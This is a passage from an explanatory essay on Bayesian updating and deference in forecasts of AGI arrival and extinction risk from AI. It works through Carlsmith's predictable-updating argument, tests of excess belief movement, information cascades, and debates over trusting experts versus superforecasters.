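|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case by mid-2028 | 75% | 25% |
| House passes a qualifying bill | 70% | 85% |
| Senate passes it, alone or inside a larger bill | 30% | 60% |
| Trump signs it or Congress overrides him | 40% | 65% |
| Law enacted, given this case | 8.4% | 33% |

The total is 0.75 × 8.4% + 0.25 × 33%, or about 15%. Averaging this with the 8% from the outside view gives a forecast of 11%. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer to the nearest percentage point.

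All the percentages in the table are judgments, and some affect the estimate more than others. Raising the chance of a grave incident to 50% would raise the inside-view estimate from 15% to 21%. Halving the chance of getting past the president in both columns would lower it to 7%. The easiest assumption to check early is the 30% for the Senate. If four Republican senators sponsored a qualifying bill during 2027, a forecaster might double that figure, which would raise the inside-view estimate to 21% even if the chance of an incident stayed the same.

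## Checking whether a change of view was reasonable

In the worked forecast of a federal law, the inside-view estimate would rise from 15% to 21% if four Republican senators sponsored a qualifying bill during 2027. A forecaster who plans to raise the estimate in that case must also plan to lower it if the sponsors don't appear. If there is a 25% chance that they appear, the estimate must fall to 13% if they don't, because 0.25 × 21% + 0.75 × 13% = 15%. A forecaster who would stay at 15% without the sponsors should already have an estimate of 16.5%.

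The general rule is that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of the probabilities a person might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. It holds because a hypothesis H can be true either together with a piece of evidence E or without it:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Yudkowsky named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example of a breach comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches in seventeenth-century Germany. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took that as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. Fleeing and staying can't both be evidence of guilt. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith recalls a similar remark from 2018, when he overheard someone who was worried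 about AI offer to accept "empirical arguments for concern, but only a priori arguments for comfort".

### A model that has not arrived yet

Carlsmith's main example is GPT-6, a hypothetical future model when he wrote. Suppose a forecaster gives it an 80% chance of being alarmingly capable, and would put the probability of existential catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their current probability of catastrophe should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

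Carlsmith thinks people often give a much lower figure because a model they haven't seen doesn't feel real to them. They may say 10% without thinking about GPT-6. Or they may think about it abstractly, guess that a very capable version would bring them to 20%, and arrive at 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. If using the model would actually bring them to 50%, their present and future estimates are inconsistent, and in principle someone could exploit this with a bet. For example, the bet could involve a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. Today they would agree to sell the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be very capable, because they expect to value it at $20 by then. If GPT-6 is that capable, they will value the ticket at $50 and have to sell it at a loss.

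The rule constrains only the average of future estimates, so a forecaster can still predict which way the next change will probably go. At 42%, the forecaster has an 80% chance of rising 8 points and a 20% chance of falling 32 points, so the expected change is zero. Carlsmith's simplest case is someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly move up to 100%, but they shouldn't do so in advance, because there is a 1% chance that they will drop to zero.

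Evidence tends to move people toward the truth, so a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example with two hypotheses that start at 50% each. The first hypothesis's expected probability after seeing the data is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. The average is still 50%, but someone who later learns the answer will typically find that the estimates had moved toward it.

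A steady drift is therefore poor evidence that forecasters react too slowly. A better test is whether a rise on one day makes a rise on the next more likely, and *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* applied it to about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A rise was more often followed by a fall, probably because small random movements reversed themselves. On the questions with the most predictions, forecasts perhaps had a slight tendency to keep moving in the same direction, but the writer wasn't convinced that this was real.

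Carlsmith also describes a case, suggested by the researcher Katja Grace, in which a person should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. Your probability of dying is therefore 8% now. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, in which case your probability of dying will rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, it will fall to zero.

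Someone who thinks AGI is likely this century but probably survivable is in a similar position. Their estimate of the risk should rise as a stall in AI progress becomes less likely, and fall again only once AGI has arrived and proved manageable. This holds only if there is no early evidence about how dangerous AGI will be. If you could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, the silence would reassure you even as the missing sign worried you.

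### How much a probability can grow

Although a rise can be predictable, its size has a limit. Write p for today's probability and q for the chance that it will later reach at least x times p. Those cases alone contribute at least q × x × p to the expected value, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. Since the total must equal p,

q × x × p ≤ p, so q ≤ 1/x

A forecaster at 5% can therefore expect at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 20%. The limit applies to any point in the future because, even if the forecaster stopped counting the first time the estimate reached 20%, the average estimate at the stopping point would still be 5%. The chance is a full quarter only if the estimate falls to zero in all other cases. If it falls only to 2%, the chance is one in six.

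The limit is severe for people who give very small probabilities. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million and later called that too generous. Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. Carlsmith also imagines a sceptic who stays below one in 1,000 because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, then the estimate should already be above one in 1,000, because 10% of 1% is one in 1,000.

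A related limit applies to a particular piece of evidence. Since H and E can't be true together more often than H is true,

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

An event that a forecaster thought 80% likely can multiply any other probability by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. In the boat example, the missing sign has exactly that effect, because there is no danger without a waterfall. An impressive new model should therefore have little effect on how worried someone is if they expected it. If they become much more worried, they were probably not using what they already knew.

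Carlsmith admits to this error himself. In April 2023 he read a paper in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation too. But a year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see such agents one day. If he had put that probability at 95%, seeing them could justify raising his estimate that he lives in a simulation by at most about a twentieth of its value.

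### Carlsmith's own 5%

Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to his 2021 report, in which he gave a 5% probability to catastrophe by 2070 and 65% to the necessary AI systems becoming feasible by then. These figures implied that if such systems were built, he would put the probability of catastrophe at about 8% (5/65). But when he imagined facing machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion, possibly billions of them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would make him. He concluded that 5% had been too low and soon more than doubled it.

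If he kept his 65% probability that the systems will become feasible, his revised figure of more than 10% implies a risk above 15% once they are. Someone with the same 65% who expected to put the risk at 30% at that point should put it at almost 20% today.

Carlsmith notes that in 2021 he should have thought his estimate had less than a 50% chance of more than doubling. He isn't sure that he received enough alarming evidence afterwards to justify the change, and he thinks he may have been wrong. The doubling itself is weak evidence of a mistake, because a consistent forecaster could double an estimate almost half the time. The mismatch between 8% and the fear he expected to feel is better evidence, if that fear would be a sound guide to the danger.

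### Comparing movement with what a forecaster has learned

Carlsmith could examine his own reasons, but an outsider often has only a series of published probabilities. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for such a series. Augenblick and Rabin reasoned that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something, and so should become more certain on average.

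They measure movement by squaring each change in probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, write p for today's probability and r for tomorrow's. Movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

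(r − p)² − [p(1 − p) − r(1 − r)] = (2p − 1)(p − r)

Today p is known, and the expected value of r is p, so the right-hand side has an expected value of zero. The same is true of every later step, and therefore of the whole series.

For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

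Now take an invented forecaster who estimates six times whether a law will pass, after which it does.

| Stage | Probability | Change in points | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 50% | | |
| Second | 70% | +20 | 0.0400 |
| Third | 40% | −30 | 0.0900 |
| Fourth | 65% | +25 | 0.0625 |
| Fifth | 35% | −30 | 0.0900 |
| Sixth | 60% | +25 | 0.0625 |
| Law passes | 100% | +40 | 0.1600 |
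| Total | | | 0.5050 |

The forecaster's movement totaled 0.505, about twice the 0.25 one would expect on average, given that the uncertainty fell from 0.25 to zero. This looks like overreaction, but it could also be bad luck, because the news may really have been contradictory, with a sponsor one month and a veto threat the next. Since movement can't be negative and averages 0.25, a total of 0.505 or more could occur up to half the time even if the forecaster made no error.

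Rejecting a single series at the usual 5% level by this argument requires a total movement of 5. Augenblick and Rabin lower the threshold to 2.69 and then, with a harder proof, to about 2.07, which is still equivalent to 23 swings of 30 points each. They also show that no single series can have suspiciously little movement. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly, and if he never makes one, the probability rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. A forecaster who ignores bad news could produce this series, but so could one who never received any.

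The test becomes useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Volunteers whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made some careless. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

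Base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to what one believed before the latest news, can cause excess movement. In a simulation, forecasters who gave their earlier beliefs 85% of the proper weight moved 66% too much. Overreacting to each new signal also causes excess movement, while underreacting causes too little.

A forecaster can make both of the last two errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they will react too much to each product demonstration and too little to a major result. A test of total movement could miss this, because the two errors may cancel out.

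Passing the test doesn't make a forecaster right. Someone who starts from a badly mistaken probability, or never hears some of the evidence, can still pass. Any first step from exactly 50% also passes, however unreasonable, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

### Why a median date can keep moving later

All of this applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving by the end of 2040, but not to the median date of arrival. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, starting in 2027, and sees no reason to change that figure. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.95^n, which falls below one half in the fourteenth year, so the median date is 2040. If 2027 passes without AGI, the fourteen years are counted from 2028 and the median moves to 2041.

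| Start of year, with no AGI yet | Chance of AGI by the end of 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 51% | 2040 |
| 2028 | 49% | 2041 |
| 2030 | 43% | 2043 |
| 2035 | 26% | 2048 |
| 2040 | 5% | 2053 |

The forecaster has made no error, although the median moves a year later every year and a critic could accuse them of always placing AGI just out of reach. At the start of 2027, there was a 5% chance that AGI would arrive that year, raising the probability in the middle column to 100%, and a 95% chance that it would not, lowering the probability to 48.7%. The weighted average is 51%, as the rule requires. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* gives the same example with a ten-sided die rolled once a day. The chance of rolling a zero within ten days starts at 65% and, if no zero comes up, falls every day until it reaches 0%.

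The rule doesn't apply to medians because they aren't averages. In the example, there is a 95% chance that next year's median will be 2041 and a 5% chance that AGI will have arrived in 2027. The average of those dates is about 2040.3, later than today's median of 2040. The rule does apply to the mean date, which is 2046 today and has the same expected value next year (0.95 × 2047 + 0.05 × 2027 = 2046).

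The thresholds for too much movement in probabilities don't carry over to dates, even to a mean date. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so an observer can tell whether a change is large, but dates have no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. For example, a forecaster who sees a small chance that AGI will take 1,000 years can move the mean by a decade by changing that chance by one percentage point. To judge the movement, an observer would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about the date.

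The later median on Metaculus and the later date the AI Futures Project gave in 2025 are therefore not by themselves signs of error. The simplest check is to ask the forecaster at different times for the probability of arrival by the same year, and to compare the answers.

### Distrust of one's later judgment

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a person's current probability for a claim should equal the probability they expect to have in the future. Briggs examines this principle, called Reflection, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009). It goes beyond the theorem about evidence, because people's future beliefs may come from something other than evidence. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that critics mostly relied on cases like that of Ulysses, who knew he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Carlsmith's example is a person with a phobia of flying. They know they will think a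 crash much more likely once aboard, but this is no reason to think so today.

Green and Hitchcock (*Reflections on reflection*, 1994) argue that such counterexamples are less decisive than they look if the principle is interpreted properly. Briggs instead restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will update properly on true evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so for most people the rule is a consistency check with a correction for expected errors. Suppose the forecaster in the GPT-6 example expects to say 50% after seeing the model, but thinks that 20 of those points would come from panic. The forecaster should then use 30% in place of 50%, which makes today's figure 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

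Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He adds that he should also take it seriously if he meets an advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected. The correction for panic is easy to abuse, because a sceptic can use it to dismiss any future alarm, and a worried person can likewise call any future calm complacency. Forecasters can make this harder by writing down the size of the correction beforehand, with reasons.

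### Arguments that nobody had considered

The rule assumes that a forecaster has already considered everything they might learn. A person who has never heard the argument that power helps with almost any objective can't have assigned a probability to finding it convincing. When they hear it, their estimate may jump from 1% to 15% even though nothing in the world has changed.

Carlsmith advises people in such cases to say "oops" and adopt the better estimate. He imagines someone who once said 0.00002% and, after seeing AI systems deceive people or run laboratories, now thinks 20% is right. By the old estimate, this change had at most a one-in-a-million chance of happening. But the old estimate was probably careless and not based on a considered view of future evidence, so it would be a mistake to hold the new one down for consistency. He compares this to someone who, when pressed for the probability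 that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50 and then one in 10^40 without having received astonishing evidence in between.

A change that breaks the growth limit may therefore show that the earlier estimate was poor, without casting doubt on the later one. Not having heard the arguments is a better excuse for a newcomer than for a specialist. Carlsmith had analysed the main arguments at length before he gave his 5%, so hearing them for the first time could hardly explain his change of view, and he doesn't claim that it does. Even a newcomer can allow for unknown arguments to some extent. Someone who knows that experts disagree, but has read neither side, should expect their estimate to move a lot and shouldn't start from an extreme figure.

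### Groups

The rule applies to one person's probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a survey median whose respondents have changed. Even when the respondents stay the same, their average need not change the way one rational person's probability would. Alice and Bob, who put extinction at 1% and 40%, agreed on what explosive growth would mean but disagreed about whether it would come. Their average is 20.5%. Once it is clear whether explosive growth will come, Alice expects the average to fall to about 1%, while Bob expects it to rise to about 40%. An observer who shares Alice's view of growth can predict that the average will probably fall a long way, even though Alice and Bob are both following Bayes' rule.

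Adding more people doesn't necessarily provide more evidence about whether a group reacts reasonably. Augenblick and Rabin's study of volunteers covered 291 separate events, and they accounted for people forecasting the same event having seen the same news. AI researchers estimating the risk of extinction are all forecasting one event. If 1,000 of them become more worried after the same model release, the evidence is much closer to one series of forecasts than to 1,000 independent ones.

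The median in the AI Impacts surveys could therefore have doubled from 5% to 10% through reasonable updating, even if the same people had answered both times. A better test would follow the same researchers across many questions that resolve within a few years, and compare how far their probabilities moved with how much their uncertainty fell. That would show whether they tend to overreact to news about AI, though a researcher who reacts well to news about next year's models may still misjudge what those models imply about extinction.

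## Adjusting trust in a group after its views have moved

When a group changes its forecast, an outsider has to decide how far to move toward the new figure and whether to trust the group more or less than before. Both decisions depend on why the forecast changed. The members may have responded to evidence or to one another, or the group's membership may have changed.

| Cause | What an outsider would expect to see | What it implies for trust |
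|---|---|---|
| New evidence | The same people move soon after an event, including people who have no contact with one another, and they can say what persuaded them | The new figure deserves more weight than the old one, though a large correction also means a large earlier error |
| Influence | The same people move after a respected member speaks, and their forecasts bunch together without new reasons | The whole group counts for little more than the member it followed |
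| New members | The average moves, but people who were there throughout do not | Nobody has changed their mind, so trust depends on whether the newcomers know more than the people who left |

Following individuals is one way to rule out the third cause. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) does this for well-known forecasters who had given a date for AGI at least twice. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, nearly all who changed their date moved it later, and between January and April 2026 everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. The definitions of AGI vary, as noted in the post, and the Metaculus community is counted as an individual even though its membership changes.

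The other two causes are harder to separate, because people should move in the same direction whether they have all seen the same new models or have read one another's forecasts. The post's author took this shared shift as a reason to change their own view too. That makes sense for someone who hasn't seen the evidence that persuaded the others, but anyone who has already allowed for that evidence would be counting it twice.

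### Scoring a record by likelihood ratio

A group's past forecasts are another guide to how much to trust its new one. A reader can compare two forecasters by dividing the probability one gave to what happened by the probability the other gave. The result is a likelihood ratio, and the ratios for independent outcomes can be multiplied together.

In the 2022 tournament, the domain experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted.

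| Outcome | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| QuALITY | 2.2 | 17 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 3.7 | 65 |

A reader who started with no preference between the groups and treats the four outcomes as independent would now be 98.5% sure that the experts had the better picture of AI progress. But all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in AI. If they count as a single piece of evidence, a fair summary is the geometric mean of the four ratios, 65^(1/4), or about 2.8 to 1, which would make the reader only 74% sure. Counting them as two pieces of evidence gives 8 to 1. The low end of this range seems closer to the truth, since three of the outcomes are written tests of language models and two are about mathematics.

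The ratio compares the two groups but doesn't show that either forecast well. A forecaster who had given each result a 50% chance would have beaten the experts by 31 to 1. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment, run by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on tests including MATH. The two misses overlap because MATH appears in both records, but together they are a reason to adjust both groups' forecasts of AI progress upward.

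Comparing two groups' accuracy is slow when the events they forecast are unlikely. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. The superforecasters would need about 26 such non-events to offset one affirmation. On many of the tournament's short-range questions the groups gave similar answers, so the results could hardly favour either.

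The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. It scored experts on questions in their own fields, so the climate specialists' errors don't cancel what the AI specialists got right. The tie counts against a general rule that specialists forecast better. It is also a reason to be wary of singling out the AI questions after seeing which group did better on them. A reader who cares about AI has a good reason to look at those questions, but should have chosen them before seeing the results.

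The record bears less directly on extinction. A reader who gives equal weight to the experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the superforecasters' 0.38% gets an estimate of 1.7%. If the 2.8 to 1 ratio in the experts' favor applied in full to this question, the estimate would rise to 2.3%, and with 65 to 1 it would rise to 3.0%. Even the reading of the record most favorable to the experts therefore less than doubles the estimate.

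There are two reasons to expect much less than full transfer. Short-range accuracy in the tournament had no measurable link to views about long-range risk. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also disagreed with him mainly about whether people could recover from a disaster, and test scores aren't direct evidence about that.

### Information cascades and shared sources

Agreement can also look like more evidence than it is. One cause is what economists call an information cascade. Suppose people judge in turn whether a claim is true, starting from even odds. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier people decided, but not their clues. The first two follow their own clues. If both say yes, the third should say yes whatever their own clue, because two clues outweigh one. The third answer then reveals nothing about that person's clue, so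 everyone after them is in the same position.

A hundred people may agree in this way based on two clues, which together have a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4. An outsider who treated just ten of them as independent judges would calculate a ratio of (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800. If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel and the next two people are in the same position as the first two were. In the long run, the crowd settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, even though everyone in it has reasoned correctly.

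Publishing probabilities helps because they reveal more than a yes or a no, but people can still count one another's views twice. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example. Adam puts a claim at 80% and Beatrice puts it at 40%. She averages the two and announces 60%. Charlie also starts at 40%, and he averages this with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's new 60% to get 60%. If Beatrice had told him her original figure, he would have reached 53%. An outsider who now averages the three public figures gets 67%, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

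Lewis's solution is for people to keep two estimates, one based on their own reasoning and one adjusted for everyone else's views. The first is more useful to publish, because readers can combine such estimates without counting the same opinions twice. Few surveys about AI ask for the first kind, and few public statements give it.

A reader's comment on *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrates the problem with a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. Each person announces a mixture of their own estimate and the crowd's average so far. In the commenter's unpublished simulations, the more that people deferred to the crowd, the more slowly its average approached the true weight. Algebra supports this result. If everyone after the first person announces a mixture of 80% crowd average and 20% their own estimate, the first person's estimate still makes up 43% of the average after 100 people.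 That average is about as accurate as the average of five independent guesses.

People who never hear one another's opinions can still make the same mistakes if they read the same papers or trained in the same place. Suppose n people's errors are equally large and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

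n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people.

| People | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

If the errors in a group's opinions have correlation r, the group is equivalent to at most 1/r independent opinions, however large it is. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit is two, and each convert after the tenth adds almost nothing. Nobody has measured r for opinions about extinction from AI, since that would require knowing the errors.

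When several people change their minds for the same reason, each person who checked that reason still adds evidence. Suppose ten researchers change their minds after reading one paper. If the paper is sound, it persuades all of them. If it has a flaw, each careful reader has an independent 20% chance of finding it, so ten careful readers would all miss it only 11% of the time. Their agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 in favor of the paper being sound. If only one of them checked the paper and the other nine took that person's word for it, the ratio is 1/0.8, or 1.25.

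### Equal weight and epistemic modesty

Philosophers usually approach deference through disagreement between peers, meaning people with the same evidence and equal ability. Adam Elga and David Christensen defend giving a peer's opinion about as much weight as one's own. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Each should now think the other is just as likely to be right.

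Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%, and one person says 20% while the other says 80%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, so the first person has to give up the right answer because of the other's mistake. Kelly accepts that a peer's disagreement is evidence, but thinks the original evidence still counts.

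A defender of equal weight can reply that the person who is right can't tell this from their own perspective. Lewis imagines an outsider, Oliver, who knows only that Adam says 80%, Beatrice says 40% and the two are peers. Over thousands of similar disputes, Oliver will make smaller errors by choosing the midpoint than by favouring either of them. Adam knows what Oliver knows, so he should do the same. Adam's 80% already reflects his reasons, so giving them extra weight would count them twice.

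The argument assumes that the two people are peers. Elga himself noted that people who disagree about a moral or political question usually disagree about many related ones, and so may have no neutral grounds for treating each other as peers. The opponents in the 2023 collaboration were in much the same position, because they also disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long arguments. To split the difference, they would also have had to agree on how to average their final medians of 0.12% and 20%, since a plain average gives 10% and a geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

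Lewis argues that on nearly every subject a person should adopt an idealised consensus of experts, in which their own conviction counts as one peer's opinion at most. People who want to overrule the experts usually point to some bias in the profession, and he asks why their own judgment would be better. An amateur economist, for example, may share the professionals' political bias and know less economics. Lewis says that someone who believes they have a new argument should estimate what experts would think after hearing it, then publish it and find out. In his experience, even good contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance.

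He concedes that finding the right experts can be difficult. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project expected one. Choosing experts therefore raises the same problem as choosing a reference class. A modest reader who asks about extinction from AI gets 0.38% from the tournament's superforecasters, 10% from the median AI researcher surveyed in December 2024 and 20% from the concerned side of the 2023 collaboration. The three questions differ somewhat, but the answer still depends mostly on which experts the reader chooses.

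Another problem for modesty is that most philosophers who study disagreement reject Lewis's strong version, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty and admits that the exception is inelegant. He also accepts that a field would stagnate if everyone deferred, and recommends that people develop their own views but bet on the consensus. This is easier to accept as advice for readers than for researchers, because some researchers may need to believe in an unpopular idea to spend years on it.

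### Garfinkel on deference to Yudkowsky

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) is about how much to defer to a single influential person. Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, thought people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but give his probability no more weight than that of any other smart person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel was particularly concerned about "deference cascades" among newcomers.

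Garfinkel supported this with Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, at about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power. Garfinkel thinks later progress, which has required enormous amounts of data and computing power, fits Hanson's side better.

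Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked. They are good evidence that Yudkowsky has made confident mistakes about a subject close to the present one, but they can't show how he compares with other researchers, because nobody searched the others' old writing for mistakes or his for successes. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose the examples and better defended the comparison with other researchers. He still thought the examples suggested that Yudkowsky was biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

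Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people who break new ground end up with mixed records, and that more cautious people have few embarrassing predictions because they made few large claims. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence, then give the corrected view substantial weight. He found the effective altruism community's strong shift toward Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade more telling than any of Garfinkel's examples.

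How strong that movement is as evidence depends on its cause. If people examined the arguments separately and were convinced, it is good evidence. If they deferred to Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel thinks many did, they are mostly repeating his opinion. Ngo also pointed out a bias in the other direction, which is that people who publish figures already adjusted for everyone else's views look better calibrated than people who publish their own, so readers may end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring.

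Garfinkel answered that having an important idea first and judging its probability well are different skills. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Someone may adopt an idea early because they are overconfident, and may later become attached to it. People who accept it after initially dismissing it have at least shown that they can change their minds. His example was Holden Karnofsky, who publicly doubted the case for AI risk, later accepted it, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive.

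The participants also disagreed about whether the exact probability matters. Ngo thought that cutting a 90% estimate to 45% would rarely change a funding decision, and that deference is more useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave the counterexample of a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone, which he had heard second-hand was Yudkowsky's estimate. At that probability, preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one case in 10,000. At a probability below 50%, it keeps more than half its value.

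Ngo then proposed dividing resources among worldviews instead of averaging their probabilities. Shah thought this was reasonable, but noted that lowering one worldview's weight from 50% to 30% still moves a fifth of the budget. So Garfinkel's question matters to a funder under either approach.

### Whether experts on catastrophe are too pessimistic

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, assessed whether faster science is worth the added risk of engineered pandemics. He had to choose between the forecasts of the tournament's two groups, the experts and the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk roughly 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Clancy gave a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters were right.

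Clancy's main argument is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes have more reason than others to become experts on them, and their work doesn't correct this pessimism because the catastrophes rarely happen. Superforecasters, by contrast, find out when they are wrong. As a sign of general pessimism, Clancy points to forecasts of natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts, which have little to do with AI. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%.

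Clancy also relied on participants' skill at predicting one another's answers. Among superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy suggests that the best predictors understood their opponents' arguments best. But people with unusually high estimates will predict others' answers badly if they assume that others' views are somewhat similar to their own, whether or not their estimates are right.

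The record he found outside the tournament is thin. In a 2014 study, experts estimated the probability that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks and their low estimates to 1.23, and there was apparently one. If attacks occur independently, exactly one attack is about twice as probable under the low estimates as under the middle ones, which is only weak evidence for a less pessimistic view.

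Clancy could see no reason why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments. The success of the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament suggests a possible reason, that short-range questions favor people who expect little change. This expectation works well until something changes quickly, as AI did. Superforecasters had years of feedback on other subjects but still gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance.

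Selection may therefore distort both groups. If a reader applied Clancy's 3 to 1 to AI and weighed it against the experts' 2.8 to 1, the two would almost cancel, leaving a 51% chance that the superforecasters are right. Both numbers are weak evidence here, because his was about pathogens and the other was about test scores. They also concern different objections. The experts' successes on AI show that they weren't just imagining rapid progress, but people can be right about how fast a technology will advance and too pessimistic about its consequences.

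### Two groups, one procedure

The same steps apply whenever a group's view has moved:

1. Compare only the people who answered both before and after.
2. Find out what they learned in between, and whether they learned it from one another.
3. Sort the people who moved by their reasons, giving extra credit to those who checked a reason for themselves.
4. Score the group's resolved forecasts twice, treating the outcomes first as independent and then as a single piece of evidence.
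5. Decide how much of that score applies to the question at hand, and only then change the group's weight.

Many people have joined those who warned about extinction from AI before 2015. Some, such as Hinton, changed their minds, so newcomers to the field can't account for the whole shift in opinion. Many of those who became worried later cite the same evidence, the rapid improvement of language models. That improvement supports the early group's claim that powerful AI could arrive within decades. It is weaker evidence of danger, because models would also have improved quickly if advanced AI were going to be safe.

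In an invented example, the early group puts the risk at 20% and its critics put it at 1%. A reader who gives the early group 20% of the weight starts with an estimate of 4.8%. If the converts' own examination of the arguments counts as 3-to-1 evidence for the early group in total, the group's weight rises to 43% and the reader's estimate to 9.1%. Counting each of ten converts as independent 3-to-1 evidence would give almost 60,000 to 1 and raise the estimate to nearly 20%.

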